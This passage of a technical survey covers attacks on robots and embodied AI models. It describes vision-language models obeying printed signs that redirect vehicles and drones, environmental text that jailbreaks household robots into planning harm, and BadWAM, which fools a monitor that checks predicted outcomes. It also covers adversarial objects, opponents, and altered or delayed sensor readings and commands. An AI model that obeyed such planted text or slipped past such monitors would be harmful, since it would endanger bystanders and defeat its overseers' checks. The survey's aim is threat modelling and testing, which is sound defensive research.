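A robot that sees a written sign has to recognise the words and then decide whether whoever wrote them has the authority to direct it. Suppose the delivery robot passes a "wet paint" notice, a council sign that closes the pavement, and a printed request for delivery robots to leave all parcels at number 12. It should read all three. The paint notice is useful information and the council sign is an order it should follow, but anyone could have written the request about parcels.

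*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that passed the first test and failed the second. A car carrying a printed sign blocked the path of a small robot car. GPT-4o, a vision-language model (one that takes in images and text and answers in text), read the sign correctly and noted that driving forward could cause a collision. It then told the robot car to go ahead because the sign suggested that this was safe.

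Ignoring all text isn't a general solution either. Burbano and colleagues note that driverless cars already struggle with road workers who direct traffic using signs, and a car can't know all those workers in advance. Because a robot has to obey some strangers, its designers must limit which written instructions it follows and for what purposes.

### How often a printed sign changes the command

The attacker in *CHAI* can put up a sign but can't touch the vehicle or its computer. They know the standing instructions that the developers gave the model, and can try out signs on the model beforehand. A language model first proposes short phrases and learns from the ones that fail. A search program then combines the phrases with different colours to find the sign $\pi$ that works on the most pictures:

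$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(p, g(I_i; \pi)) = y_i^t\big].$$

Here $g(I_i; \pi)$ is picture $I_i$ with the sign in it, $p$ is the model's text prompt, $f$ gives the model's answer, and $y_i^t$ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. As with printed patches, one sign has to work on many pictures.

Burbano and colleagues tried this on a drone that picks a roof for an emergency landing, a drone that looks for a particular car, and a driving program called DriveLM. The table shows how often two models gave the answer the attacker wanted on pictures not used in the search.

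| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Car search | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

InternVL2.5 gave the attacker's answer on a third of the driving pictures even without a sign, and adding the sign raised that share by only 18 percentage points. The wording mattered more than the colours, but both helped. In the landing task, a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours worked on GPT-4o 6% of the time, while good phrases in plain colours worked 26% of the time and the full method worked 73% of the time.

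For the physical test, the researchers printed the signs and photographed them with the robot car's camera, in varying light and with a second car in the way. GPT-4o commanded the car to drive on in 88% of cases when the sign was on the blocking car and 93% when it stood to one side. For InternVL2.5, the rates were 54% and 42%. Without a sign, they were 4% for GPT-4o and 17% for InternVL2.5. These rates count model outputs, not collisions. The comparison pictures had no sign, so they can't show how much of the effect an unrelated sign would have had.

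The only closed-loop figure comes from a simulator, where a drone landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when that roof carried a sign. With no sign, it always chose the clear roof. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also misled the driving model in the examples shown, so a passer-by might see a sign without understanding it.

### Distance, angle and newer models

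*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who can't query the robot's system and doesn't know what its user has asked for, but does know the name the system answers to. An attacker could learn this name from a delivery robot if it were painted on the side. In a small trial with four models, all four obeyed text in a picture that addressed them by the right name, two obeyed text that used no name, and none obeyed text that addressed someone else.

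The researchers then put printed text in front of a small ground vehicle that was navigating indoors and outdoors. At each step the model chose a command, such as stopping or turning left. The attack succeeded 80% of the time on Llama 3.2 90B and 92% to 98% of the time on five other models. These rates are again the share of model outputs that contained the word the attacker wanted. The next table gives the rates at different distances and viewing angles, where 0° means the camera faces the text head-on.

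| Model | 1 m | 3 m | 5 m | 0° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 82% | 36% | 93% | 69% | 12% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 77% | 21% | 97% | 78% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 89% | 28% | 98% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 96% | 85% | 31% | 99% | 71% | 9% |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 92% | 76% | 17% | 95% | 82% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 81% | 50% | 5% | 67% | 53% | 3% |

Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to viewing angle, which is fair up to 45° but not at 60°. Their simulations overstated the attack's success at 60°, where GPT-4o followed the text in 61% to 76% of simulated cases but only 12% of real ones. In *Phantom Menace*, the simulator instead understated the damage to real robot arms.

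A low attack success rate at 5 metres offers little protection for a moving robot. At 1 metre per second, the delivery robot gets from 5 metres to 2 metres in three seconds, and the attack could succeed on any new picture it takes along the way. The direction the sign faces matters more. If a notice lies flat on a wall one metre to the side of the robot's path, the robot sees it at 79° from head-on when it is 5 metres back. The angle drops to 60° only when the robot is 1.7 metres short of the notice.

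These six models date from 2024 or earlier. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, some of them newer, on more than 200 photographs taken with smart glasses. The most vulnerable, Qwen3-VL-235B, followed printed text 67% of the time at 1 metre and 29% at 2.5 metres. Over the same distances, the rate fell from 41% to 30% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 14% to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.

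These results do not show that the problem is fading. GPT-4o, which both papers tested, scored 93% at 1 metre on the vehicle and only 26% with the glasses, but the tasks and signs differed, and Li and colleagues used a stricter measure. In a navigation task, for example, they counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the wrong direction without attributing it to the sign. Larger models were also often easier to mislead than smaller ones from the same family. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL followed the text 26% of the time at 1 metre, compared with 7% for the 7-billion-parameter version, possibly because larger models read better, which helps the attacker if nothing else about the model changes.

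### Harmful instructions on a wall

The signs described so far mostly gave false directions. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, asked whether text in a room could also make a household robot plan something its safety training should rule out, such as breaking objects or injuring a pet. Getting a model to ignore its safety training is known as a jailbreak. They call this version an indirect environmental jailbreak because the attacker never addresses the robot directly.

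One study built 3,957 harmful instructions for 544 scenes in a simulated home. One language model wrote and revised short texts, another predicted how a robot would respond, and the best version was inserted into the robot's camera image. The robot's user had made no request. GPT-4o judged whether each resulting plan was harmful.

The attack succeeded 75% of the time on Qwen3-VL, 59% on GPT-4o, 56% on Gemini 2.0, 32% on DeepSeek-VL2, 30% on GLM-4.5 and 21% on Claude 3.5. DeepSeek-VL2's low rate may reflect poor planning ability rather than caution, since it could plan only 12% of ordinary household tasks.

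Of the instructions that nobody had optimised, 29% succeeded when the researchers typed them as a user's request, and 57% succeeded when they put the same words into the scene. This difference suggests that the model's safety training had concentrated on what users type.

Other texts were meant to stop the robot from doing legitimate work. They cut the share of ordinary tasks that Qwen3-VL planned successfully from 60% to 14%, and GPT-4o's share from 53% to 13%. (The paper gives GPT-4o's relative drop as 56.6%, but its own figures imply about 75%.)

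All of this text was digitally overlaid on simulated images, which probably explains why it worked equally well, 74% to 75% of the time, on the floor, a table, a wall or the camera itself. Position mattered a great deal on Ling and colleagues' real vehicle.

The paper also does not address how the attacker would get the text into the room. An attacker who can write on a kitchen wall can usually smash the vase themselves, so the threat is more plausible if the text arrives on something the household brings in, such as a parcel, or if the attacker wants the damage to happen after they leave.

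### Harmless objects that stop a vehicle

A scene can mislead a robot that can't read, even when the robot perceives it accurately. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for ordinary objects that make a driverless car needlessly abandon its planned manoeuvre. They studied the planner, the software that decides whether to drive on, stop or change lanes, and gave it the exact position of every object so that perception errors couldn't explain its mistakes.

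A car that stops for a box in its lane is behaving correctly, so the researchers needed a definition of stopping too readily. They wrote down which objects should never matter, using common driving rules, and tested whether the planner satisfied

$$\bigwedge_{x \in O} \text{Allowed}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg\,\text{Stop}.$$

Under this formula, the car must not stop if every object $x$ in the set $O$ is of a permitted kind. Permitted objects include boxes entirely off the road, pedestrians who show no intention of entering it, and cars following behind. In other situations, the formula replaces "stop" with another failure, such as abandoning a lane change. An attack is any arrangement that meets the conditions on the formula's left side and still makes the car fail.

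The program PlanFuzz searches for such arrangements by moving objects around and measuring how close the planner's code comes to the wrong decision. It found nine flaws, seven in Baidu Apollo and two in Autoware. Four of the situations follow.

| Situation | What the attacker adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Following a lane (both systems) | Boxes beside the lane | The car stops permanently |
| Junction with stop signs (Apollo) | Parked bicycles off the road | The car waits for them to go first, forever |
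| Junction with traffic lights (Apollo) | A pedestrian standing off the road | The car never crosses |
| Changing lanes (Apollo) | A car close behind | The car stays in its lane and misses its turn |

The first flaw arises because Apollo keeps 0.4 metres away from any stationary object. If a lane is 2.7 metres wide and there is a box just outside each edge, the planner calculates 2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres of free space. The car is 2.11 metres wide, so the planner treats the empty lane as blocked.

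In a simulator, a car running Autoware stopped about 10 metres before two such boxes and was still there half an hour later. Wan and colleagues also drove a real car by hand past a box and a bin in a car park and ran Autoware on the recorded lidar data, and it decided to stop in every frame. Real sensor data therefore led to the same decision, but the experiment didn't show a real self-driving car stopping. The researchers also didn't test any company's private software.

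Only one of the nine flaws looks like a programming error. The other eight come from deliberate caution, which makes them hard to fix. For example, a delivery robot that is 0.6 metres wide and keeps 0.4 metres from obstacles needs a 1.4-metre gap between two bins. With a margin of 0.2 metres it could fit through a 1-metre gap, but it would pass closer to people's feet. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that shrink when the vehicle slows down, but they didn't build or test them.

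### Opponents that exploit a policy

A person or another robot may also cause a robot to fail. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) studied this with pairs of simulated robots, including humanoids facing each other in a penalty shootout or in a round arena. The victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps by self-play, practising against earlier versions of their opponent.

The attacker controls only the opponent's body and can't alter the victim's observations. Let $\pi$ be the victim's policy and $\mu$ the opponent's. Both act on the same world:

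$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, b_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t), \quad b_t \sim \mu(\cdot \mid s_t).$$

If the victim's policy $\pi$ is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. The attacker can then use ordinary reinforcement learning to search for the policy $\mu$ that beats the victim most often, without access to the victim's internals.

The resulting opponents reliably beat the victims without playing well in any normal sense, often with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. In one game, a victim that couldn't see its opponent's position resisted the attack better than one that could, which suggests that the strange movements worked by confusing the victim's policy. Victims that could see the opponent still received accurate observations of its position and movements.

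Some of the later findings on Apollo are similar. A driver who follows closely can prevent a lane change, and a pedestrian who is already leaving a junction can trigger emergency braking. Apollo's planner follows hand-written rules, so these cases show that exploiting a robot through ordinary movement doesn't require a neural network on either side. They don't show that newer learned policies share the humanoids' weakness.

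### What limits the attacker instead of a norm

A norm measures distance from a clean input. For a notice on a gate, it is unclear whether the clean input is the gate with no notice, with a blank sheet, or with yesterday's notice. Even if the analyst picks one, the distance is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Replacing "left" with "right" on a sign changes few pixels but reverses the meaning. Printing the same word in white on black instead of black on white changes almost every pixel without affecting what the sign means.

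In attacks that use roadside boxes or opponents, the robot observes the true state. The distance between its reading and the correct one is well defined but zero, so the attack fits inside every norm ball around the correct reading. A proof that the planner withstands all reading errors up to $\epsilon$ therefore does not show that its decision on the correct reading is sensible.

The threat model therefore has to limit what the attacker may put into the world. Wan and colleagues used driving rules to set these limits. Ling and colleagues excluded places that an attacker couldn't reach or lawfully use, such as the middle of a road. *Devil in the Lens* allowed at most 15 words, which had to be words that could plausibly appear in the scene. Here are possible limits for the two running examples.

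| What the attacker adds | Plausible content | Lawful behaviour | Physical reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notice on the delivery robot's route | At most 15 words that a resident might post | On the attacker's own gate | Facing the pavement, legible from 3 m |
| Objects beside the pavement | Bins, boxes, bicycles | Entirely off the pavement | What one person can carry in one trip |
| A person near the robot | Ordinary walking and standing | No contact, no blocking | One street, ten minutes |
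| Text on the arm's table | A product label | Nothing that trespassing would require | On an object that the user brings in |

These limits are less exact than $\epsilon$, and some need human judgement. As with printed cards, only people who know the place can tell whether a notice looks plausible there.

### What an adversary adds to a safety failure

These could also be seen as plain safety failures, since a car that stops for a parked bicycle is badly designed, and its developers should fix it, whether or not anyone put the bicycle there to stop it. Wan and colleagues accept that the same behaviour can occur without an attacker, but argue that an attacker can cause it more often and choose where it happens, for example on a motorway exit or in front of a fire station.

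Suppose an unlucky arrangement of bins stops the delivery robot on one trip in 10,000. In a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day, this would happen about once every ten days, somewhere in the city, and the company might reasonably accept that. But someone who knows the arrangement can recreate it every morning on the same street and stop every robot that runs the same software. The risk on that street then can't be estimated from how often the arrangement occurs by chance.

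An attacker could also put the bins in the robot's way, just as protesters have immobilised cars with traffic cones. But someone would soon move them, as someone would soon fix a flattened stop sign. People may leave a bin alone, though, if it is where bins normally stand.

How much the adversary adds depends on how rare the trigger is, and roadside objects that act as triggers may not be very rare. In scenes where PlanFuzz had already found flaws, its guided search took 46 seconds on average to find each one again, and random placement under the same driving rules took only 208 seconds. A general-purpose testing tool without those rules found nothing in 24 hours. Developers could therefore find many of these flaws through ordinary safety testing if they test for excessive caution as well as collisions.

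The objection is much weaker for written instructions and trained opponents. A poster that addresses a delivery robot by name is deliberate, and the humanoids had practised for hundreds of millions of steps without learning to cope with the opponents that later beat them. Driving more miles or playing more games of the usual kind would reveal such failures slowly. Testers have to search for the worst case that the threat model allows, and search again after each repair, because an attacker can switch to bicycles once boxes stop working.

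## Attacks spread over time and attacks on commands

An attacker who can change each sensor reading only slightly can still cause a large error over time. Suppose the delivery robot estimates its position by adding up the distances its wheel sensors report ten times a second. If an attacker adds 1 cm to every report, the estimate is 6 metres off after a minute, because 600 errors of 1 cm have accumulated. If the attacker instead adds 1 cm to every reading from a sensor that measures position directly, the estimate is never more than 1 cm off, even though the norm of the change at each step is the same.

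A constant error can also do more damage the farther the robot drives. If the robot's heading is wrong by one degree and nothing corrects it, it ends up 0.87 metres to one side after 50 metres (50 × sin 1°). A robot 0.6 metres wide that started in the middle of a two-metre pavement would then have a wheel over the kerb.

### Four limits on an attack over time

A threat model can limit an attack over time in at least four ways. The table gives an example of each, with illustrative numbers, for one minute of direct position readings, again taken ten times a second. Here $\delta_t$ is the error the attacker adds at step $t$.

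| Limit | Formula | Largest error allowed | What might impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per step | $\lVert\delta_t\rVert \le 5$ cm | 5 cm for the whole minute | An alarm that checks each position against another sensor |
| Per episode | $\sum_t \lVert\delta_t\rVert \le 3$ m | 3 m in one reading, or 5 mm in all 600 | An alarm that adds up residuals, or the attacker's energy supply |
| Rate of change | $\lVert\delta_t - \delta_{t-1}\rVert \le 1$ cm | 6 m at the end of the minute | An alarm for sudden jumps |
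| Number of attacked steps | $\delta_t \ne 0$ in at most 10 steps | Any size, for one second in total | The time the attacker can spend within range |

These limits can be combined. With a rate limit of 1 cm per reading and a per-step limit of 50 cm, the false position can drift from the true one for five seconds before it reaches the per-step limit. A limit on the number of attacked steps is hard to interpret without the length of the task, because ten steps are less than 2% of a one-minute drive but all of a one-second grasp.

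### Choosing the moment

The 2017 attacks on Atari agents altered every frame. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted to alter fewer, partly to avoid detection. In Pong, an altered frame makes no difference to the score while the ball is far from the paddle, but it can make the agent miss when the ball is close. They wrote the attacker's problem as

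$$\min_{b,\,\delta} \; R(\bar{s}_1, \dots, \bar{s}_L), \qquad \bar{s}_t = s_t + b_t\,\delta_t, \quad b_t \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_t b_t \le \Gamma.$$

Here $R$ is the agent's expected total reward over $L$ steps, $b_t$ is 1 on the steps the attacker chooses, and $\Gamma$ is the greatest number of steps they may attack. There are $2^L$ ways to choose the steps, so Lin and colleagues used a rule of thumb and attacked whenever the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions exceeded a threshold. The choice of action probably matters if the agent chooses "up" with a probability of 0.95 and "down" with 0.01, but probably doesn't if all its actions are about equally likely.

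On average across five Atari games, attacking a quarter of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking all of them. The rule for choosing those steps requires the agent's action probabilities at every step, and the attack itself used the agent's network. However, someone standing near the tabletop arm could choose a good moment just by watching for the gripper to close. Attacking fewer frames doesn't hide the attack from an alarm that reacts to a single strange frame.

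Lin and colleagues' second attack steered the agent to a chosen state. The attacker used a program that predicts future video frames to find a sequence of actions leading there, then altered the current frame so that the agent took the first action. The attacker then planned again from the state the agent had reached. For targets less than 40 steps away, this succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It worked less well in the other two, where enemies appear at random and the video predictions were less accurate. Pedestrians would cause the same difficulty on a pavement. The researchers generated the targets with random actions, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could steer the agent to any state.

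Object-tracking software relies on earlier frames, so a brief error can last. The survey by Li and colleagues lists an attack that alters only a few frames but causes long-term tracking failures.

Some robots also use earlier views to make decisions. *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) attacked agents that move through simulated homes to answer questions, such as which room a chessboard is in. The method estimated how much each recent view contributed to the correct answer, then altered the texture or shape of objects in the three most important views. For the chessboard question, it altered a sofa and a laptop because they indicate that the room is a living room.

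The attack could change each pixel value by at most 32 levels out of 255 per frame. This limit applied to the final image because shape and texture have different units. It did not restrict the number of affected frames, which depends on where the agent goes, since an altered sofa stays in the room. The attack did more damage than earlier methods that treated the scene as static. It also assumes that the attacker can redesign the furniture, which is easy in a simulator but hard in someone's home.

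### Effects that outlast a patch

After a printed adversarial patch is removed from beside a robot arm, the arm is still where the patch led it. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured how often a model could still finish its task from there. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, which issues movements in chunks of eight at 20 movements a second, so each chunk lasts 0.4 seconds. A patch that stayed in view throughout cut the model's success rate from 91% to 9% on LIBERO's longest tasks and from 94% to 20% on LIBERO-Goal, another group of tasks.

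The researchers then removed the patch at different times, measured from the "onset", when the patch first changed the predicted movements clearly more than a random patch does. They saved the simulator's state at the onset and at later points, then let the same model run the remaining steps from each saved state without the patch.

A lower recovery rate could simply mean that the patch had hidden part of the scene or caused large errors. To test this, Wu and colleagues made comparison runs with either a random patch or no patch but random errors added to the movements. These errors were as large as those the optimised patch caused, and their direction changed with each chunk in one version and stayed the same in another. The table shows how often the model finished LIBERO's longest tasks afterwards.

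| Duration after onset | Optimised patch | Random patch | Equal errors, changing direction | Equal errors, fixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 78% | 95% | 97% | 92% |
| 0.4 s | 71% | 93% | 97% | 96% |
| 0.8 s | 65% | 95% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 s | 36% | 96% | 90% | 87% |

All the runs with neither a patch nor added errors succeeded. After two seconds, the gap between the optimised patch and the fixed-direction errors was 51 percentage points (95% confidence interval 38 to 62). On LIBERO-Goal, the gap was 46 points. These gaps are good evidence that the size and steadiness of the errors don't explain the lasting damage, though Wu and colleagues could not identify what does. The original OpenVLA, which doesn't use chunks, also recovered less often after the optimised patch. At two seconds, it recovered 3% of the time, compared with 42% after a random patch.

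The failures described as "lasting" here were not necessarily permanent. No object left the workspace, and every failed run ended because the model ran out of steps, so some might have succeeded with more time. On a real table, a cup could fall and break, which would make the failure permanent. The patch was also digital and always in the same place in the image, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effects of a real card would last.

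The researchers also tested how quickly a defence must act. They retrained the model on states produced by the attack, then switched to the retrained version one or five chunks after the attack began, with the patch still in view. On the longest tasks, 47% of runs recovered after the early switch and about 20% after the late one, compared with 8% without a switch. On LIBERO-Goal, the figures were 88%, 39% and 21%. Waiting an extra 1.6 seconds removed roughly 70% of the benefit. Ordinary retraining on images with patches worked about as well, so the delay mattered more than the choice between these methods. An alarm that goes off only after two seconds of suspicious readings may be too slow for this arm, even if it detects every attack.

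### Delay, replay and freezing

An attacker can leave every reading intact and change only when it arrives. In a delay attack, the robot receives an old reading $o_{t-d}$ instead of the current reading $o_t$. In a replay attack, it receives a recording of earlier readings, possibly from another day. An attacker can also freeze the input by sending the same reading repeatedly.

If images reach a delivery robot half a second late while it drives at 1 metre per second, they show the street from half a metre behind its current position. A pedestrian crossing its path at 1.4 metres per second is 0.7 metres from where the images show them. In the lidar attack described earlier, a delay of one frame was enough to ruin object detection.

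A norm is a poor limit for attacks that delay or replay messages because the size of the change depends on the scene. If nothing moves, a delayed picture is identical to the current one, and the difference becomes large only when someone steps into view. The attacker's budget should be a limit on time, such as a delay of at most 300 milliseconds or a recording no more than a day old. The threat model should also specify whether the robot checks the age of its messages, because an attacker can delay or replay a signed message without forging the signature.

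Replayed video is most convincing when the robot is standing still. If the robot moves, the video doesn't change to match, and a residual alarm may detect the discrepancy. A robot waiting to cross a road produces no such discrepancy if the recording shows the same road when it was empty.

*FreezeVLA* (2025) alters the camera image so that a robot controlled by a VLA stops moving and no longer responds to instructions. To make the altered image work for many instructions, the attack searches for wordings that resist the freeze and for an image that freezes the model despite them. It outperformed earlier attacks on three models and four sets of simulated tasks. The attacker needs access to the model's internals and must be able to change its camera images. The paper reports no tests on a real robot.

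A monitor that checks only for dangerous movements won't detect a freezing attack, because a motionless arm doesn't exceed any speed or force limit. Stopping is more dangerous in some places than in others, so the success measure for a freezing attack should include whether the robot stops, where it stops, and for how long.

Action chunks give an attacker more influence over the robot per frame. If a camera takes 20 frames a second and the model uses every eighth frame to choose the next eight movements, an attacker who alters only those frames changes 12.5% of the total but influences every movement. A limit on the number of attacked steps should therefore count the model's decisions rather than the camera's frames. An attacker with a lamp or laser who doesn't know which frames the model uses has only a one-in-eight chance of affecting a decision with a one-frame flash, and needs a flash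 of 0.4 seconds to be certain of affecting one.

Chunks also add delay even without an attack. When the arm starts the last of eight movements, the image used to choose that movement is at least 0.35 seconds old. Shorter chunks reduce this delay, but the model must run more often.

### Two models of altered commands

An attacker who changes the robot's commands doesn't have to fool its sensors. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two models of this problem. Let $\pi$ be the robot's policy, $\bar{\pi}$ the adversary's, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1. In the first model, the adversary occasionally replaces the robot's action:

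$$a \sim (1-\alpha)\,\pi(\cdot \mid s) + \alpha\,\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid s).$$

In the second, the adversary adds something to every action:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,b + \alpha\,\bar{b}, \qquad b \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s), \quad \bar{b} \sim \bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid s).$$

Suppose the delivery robot's policy commands 0.3 metres per second because a pedestrian is close, the adversary wants the maximum of 1.5, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. In the first model, on average one command in ten is 1.5 and the rest are 0.3. In the second, every command is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.42. The average command is 0.42 in both models, but the robot lurches in the first and is steadily too fast in the second. Tessler and colleagues compare the first model to a sudden push and the second to a constant force, such as the effect of a robot being heavier than expected. They call the second model "noisy", although the adversary chooses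 the noise.

In the first model, at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in a given state. In the second, the robot may do better by choosing partly at random, so that the adversary can't predict its action.

Tessler and colleagues trained simulated robots against both adversaries, mostly with $\alpha = 0.1$. In most of the tasks, the resulting policies performed better than an ordinarily trained policy when the robot's body mass was unfamiliar and when random actions replaced the policy's own. They often did better even without interference. In the pole-balancing task, however, training with occasional replacement gave worse results than ordinary training, perhaps because the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn the task.

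These results are better evidence about accidents than about attacks, because the tests used random disturbances and changes in mass rather than a trained adversary. The timing in the first model is also random, but a real attacker who can alter a tenth of the commands would choose the most damaging moments.

### Budgets across time and motors

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested how much that choice is worth. One attacker could change each command by at most $b$. The other looked ahead over $H$ steps and could divide a total budget $B$ among them as it liked. In its simplest form, this limit is

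$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \lVert\delta_t\rVert \le B.$$

The researchers set $b = B/H$ to make the comparison fair. With $B = 3$ and $H = 5$, the first attacker could change each command by 0.6, while the second could save most of its budget for one step.

In a simulated moon landing, only the attacker that looked ahead reduced the score at this budget. Both attackers did more damage with larger budgets, and the advantage of looking ahead eventually shrank. A test with a per-step limit can therefore make a robot look safe when an attacker with the same total budget could defeat it. Results were similar in simulated walking tasks, although the per-step attack sometimes worked there too.

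The second attacker also chose which motor to interfere with. In one run, it stopped changing the sideways thrust after 270 steps and concentrated on the vertical thrust. The lander touched down, rose again and hovered until the run ended, wasting fuel. Lee and colleagues suggest using such attacks to find the motors that most need protection.

This attacker must be able to change commands on their way to the motors, and needs access to the policy's internals and a copy of the training environment to simulate what happens next. The paper also doesn't measure whether anyone would notice the changes, and a change of 0.6 is large when the lander's commands range from −1 to 1.

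### Harm and detection

In *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) limited how detectable an attack on commands could be. The control channel carries commands from the policy to the motors. Their measure of detectability comes from information theory, like the KL budget for false observations. Because the exact problem is hard to solve, they used an upper bound on detectability instead. The best attack in this simpler problem is a fixed, partly random rule. They tested it on an inventory problem and a linear dynamical system, where it reduced performance and was harder to detect.

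A simple calculation shows why an attacker might be patient. Suppose a robot's speed normally varies around the commanded value with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1 metres per second, independently at each of ten steps a second. If the attacker adds a constant $\mu$ to every speed command, the KL divergence per step is

$$\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If the attacker adds $\mu = 0.02$ metres per second to the robot's speed, the robot travels 1.2 metres too far in a minute, and the total divergence is 12 nats. With $\mu = 0.01$, the robot takes two minutes to travel the same extra distance, and the total divergence is 6 nats. Over a fixed time, the extra distance is proportional to the added speed, while the divergence is proportional to its square, so the attacker can halve the total divergence by taking twice as long. The robot's other sensors limit this strategy if they can correct the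 position during the attack.

### When a norm on commands is physical

A norm makes physical sense if the attacker adds a force to the motor's own, because the attacker's strength limits the added force. For example, when the 0.7 metre arm is stretched out horizontally, hanging a 1 kg weight from its tip adds a torque of 6.9 newton metres at the shoulder, 3.9 at the elbow (0.4 metres from the tip) and 1.0 at the wrist (0.1 metres from the tip). An L-infinity limit of 6.9 would fit the shoulder but be seven times too high for the wrist, so it is better to state the limit in kilograms and calculate the torques from it.

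The motor's torque limit matters more for an attacker who rewrites torque commands in software. Suppose the shoulder motor can produce 20 newton metres in either direction and needs 12 to hold the arm up. The attacker can add at most 8 upwards but can subtract up to 32, which would drive the arm into the table. The range of possible changes depends on the current command, and a norm ball centred on that command would describe it badly. Lee and colleagues mention another physical constraint, the energy needed to influence a motor.

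### Altered commands and faulty joints

A command can reach the motor unchanged and still produce the wrong movement. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested VLAs on simulated arms with one faulty joint. The joint was locked, restricted to part of its range, or given much more friction than normal. The table shows success rates on LIBERO, averaged over the arm's seven joints. RobustVLA trains a model against altered commands, images and instructions, and J-PARC is Jo and colleagues' defence.

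| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | π0.5 with RobustVLA | π0.5 with J-PARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 95.8% | 96.6% | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| One joint locked | 42.3% | 48.4% | 47.5% | 55.2% |
| Friction × 150 | 52.4% | 61.4% | 59.4% | 66.6% |
| Friction × 300 | 46.4% | 55.1% | 52.9% | 59.2% |

Training against altered commands didn't help with faulty joints, where RobustVLA did slightly worse than the ordinary model in every row of the results. Random changes to a command come and go, whereas a stiff joint distorts every movement that uses it. Conversely, a robot that copes with a stiff joint hasn't been shown to withstand an attacker who rewrites its commands.

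The effect varied widely between joints, which the averages don't show. π0.5 failed every task when one joint near the base was locked, often because the arm could no longer make the necessary vertical movements. It still completed 87% when a joint near the gripper was locked. Adding friction tests the model better than locking a joint, because a stiff arm can still reach the same positions. Even so, success fell by more than a third at 150 times the normal friction. Whether a real joint would ever become that stiff depends on how realistic the simulator's normal friction value is.

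Knowing which joint is faulty doesn't solve the problem. Jo and colleagues gave this information to a conventional controller so that it could move the gripper as close as possible to the position π0.5 commanded. The average success rate with a locked joint was 46.8%, slightly below that of π0.5 alone, because small errors still built up and led the arm into situations the model hadn't learned to handle. When Jo and colleagues unlocked the joint partway through a task, the success rate was lower the longer it had been locked. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed their patch.

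J-PARC estimates the fault from the joints' recent movements and corrects the commands. It was trained only on locked joints but also helped with friction. In tests on a real arm that had to move a bowl with either of two joints locked, the ordinary model failed every trial, while J-PARC succeeded in most. The correction relies on fault-free recordings of the same task, so it is not yet a general defence.

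These experiments involved no attacker, but someone who can jam a joint by hand, or change its range in the motor controller's settings, could cause some of the same faults without access to the model, the camera or the commands. A threat model that limits only changes to commands would not cover such an attack.

### Wrong actions with a plausible prediction

A world-action model also predicts how the scene will change, so a monitor could inspect that prediction before the robot moves. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) attacks the assumption that the prediction and the action agree. It makes small changes to the camera images that shift the robot's actions but barely change the predicted future. A monitor that looks only at the prediction may then approve a harmful movement. To detect the mismatch, it would have to check whether the movement would lead to the predicted scene.

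The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals but has to intercept the camera images and query the model repeatedly before each decision. In simulation, the attack cut the success rates of two models on LIBERO from about 98% to 63% and 67%. The robot often began sensibly but drifted off course over many decisions, so checking only its first movement could miss the attack.

The evidence that the predictions stay plausible is weaker than the evidence that the robots fail. In one comparison, the attack changed the predicted future only 7% less than an attack that wasn't designed to preserve it. Random noise of the same maximum size also reduced the two models' success to 71% and 75%, so about three-quarters of the damage didn't depend on the attack's design.

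## Testing in the closed loop and counting success by task

A sticker that hides a stop sign in 90% of camera frames may achieve nothing, because a car may need to detect the sign only once. Conversely, a robot arm that chooses a harmful movement only 1% of the time may fail most of its tasks, because one bad movement can knock the cup off the table. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues separate model-level failures, such as a wrong label, from system-level failures, in which the whole vehicle departs from its functional or safety requirements. An attacker who wants a crash or a stolen parcel needs a system-level failure, so a test should count those. It can proceed in six steps:

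1. State the harm as an event that an observer could see, such as the parcel arriving at the wrong door.
2. Choose the weakest attacker who could cause it.
3. Run the whole system, from sensors to motors, so that the robot's movements affect what it senses next.
4. Repeat the test over different speeds, distances, lighting and scenes.
5. Compare the results with unattacked runs and with crude attacks.
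6. Report the number of runs and the uncertainty along with the success rate.

### The harm and the attacker

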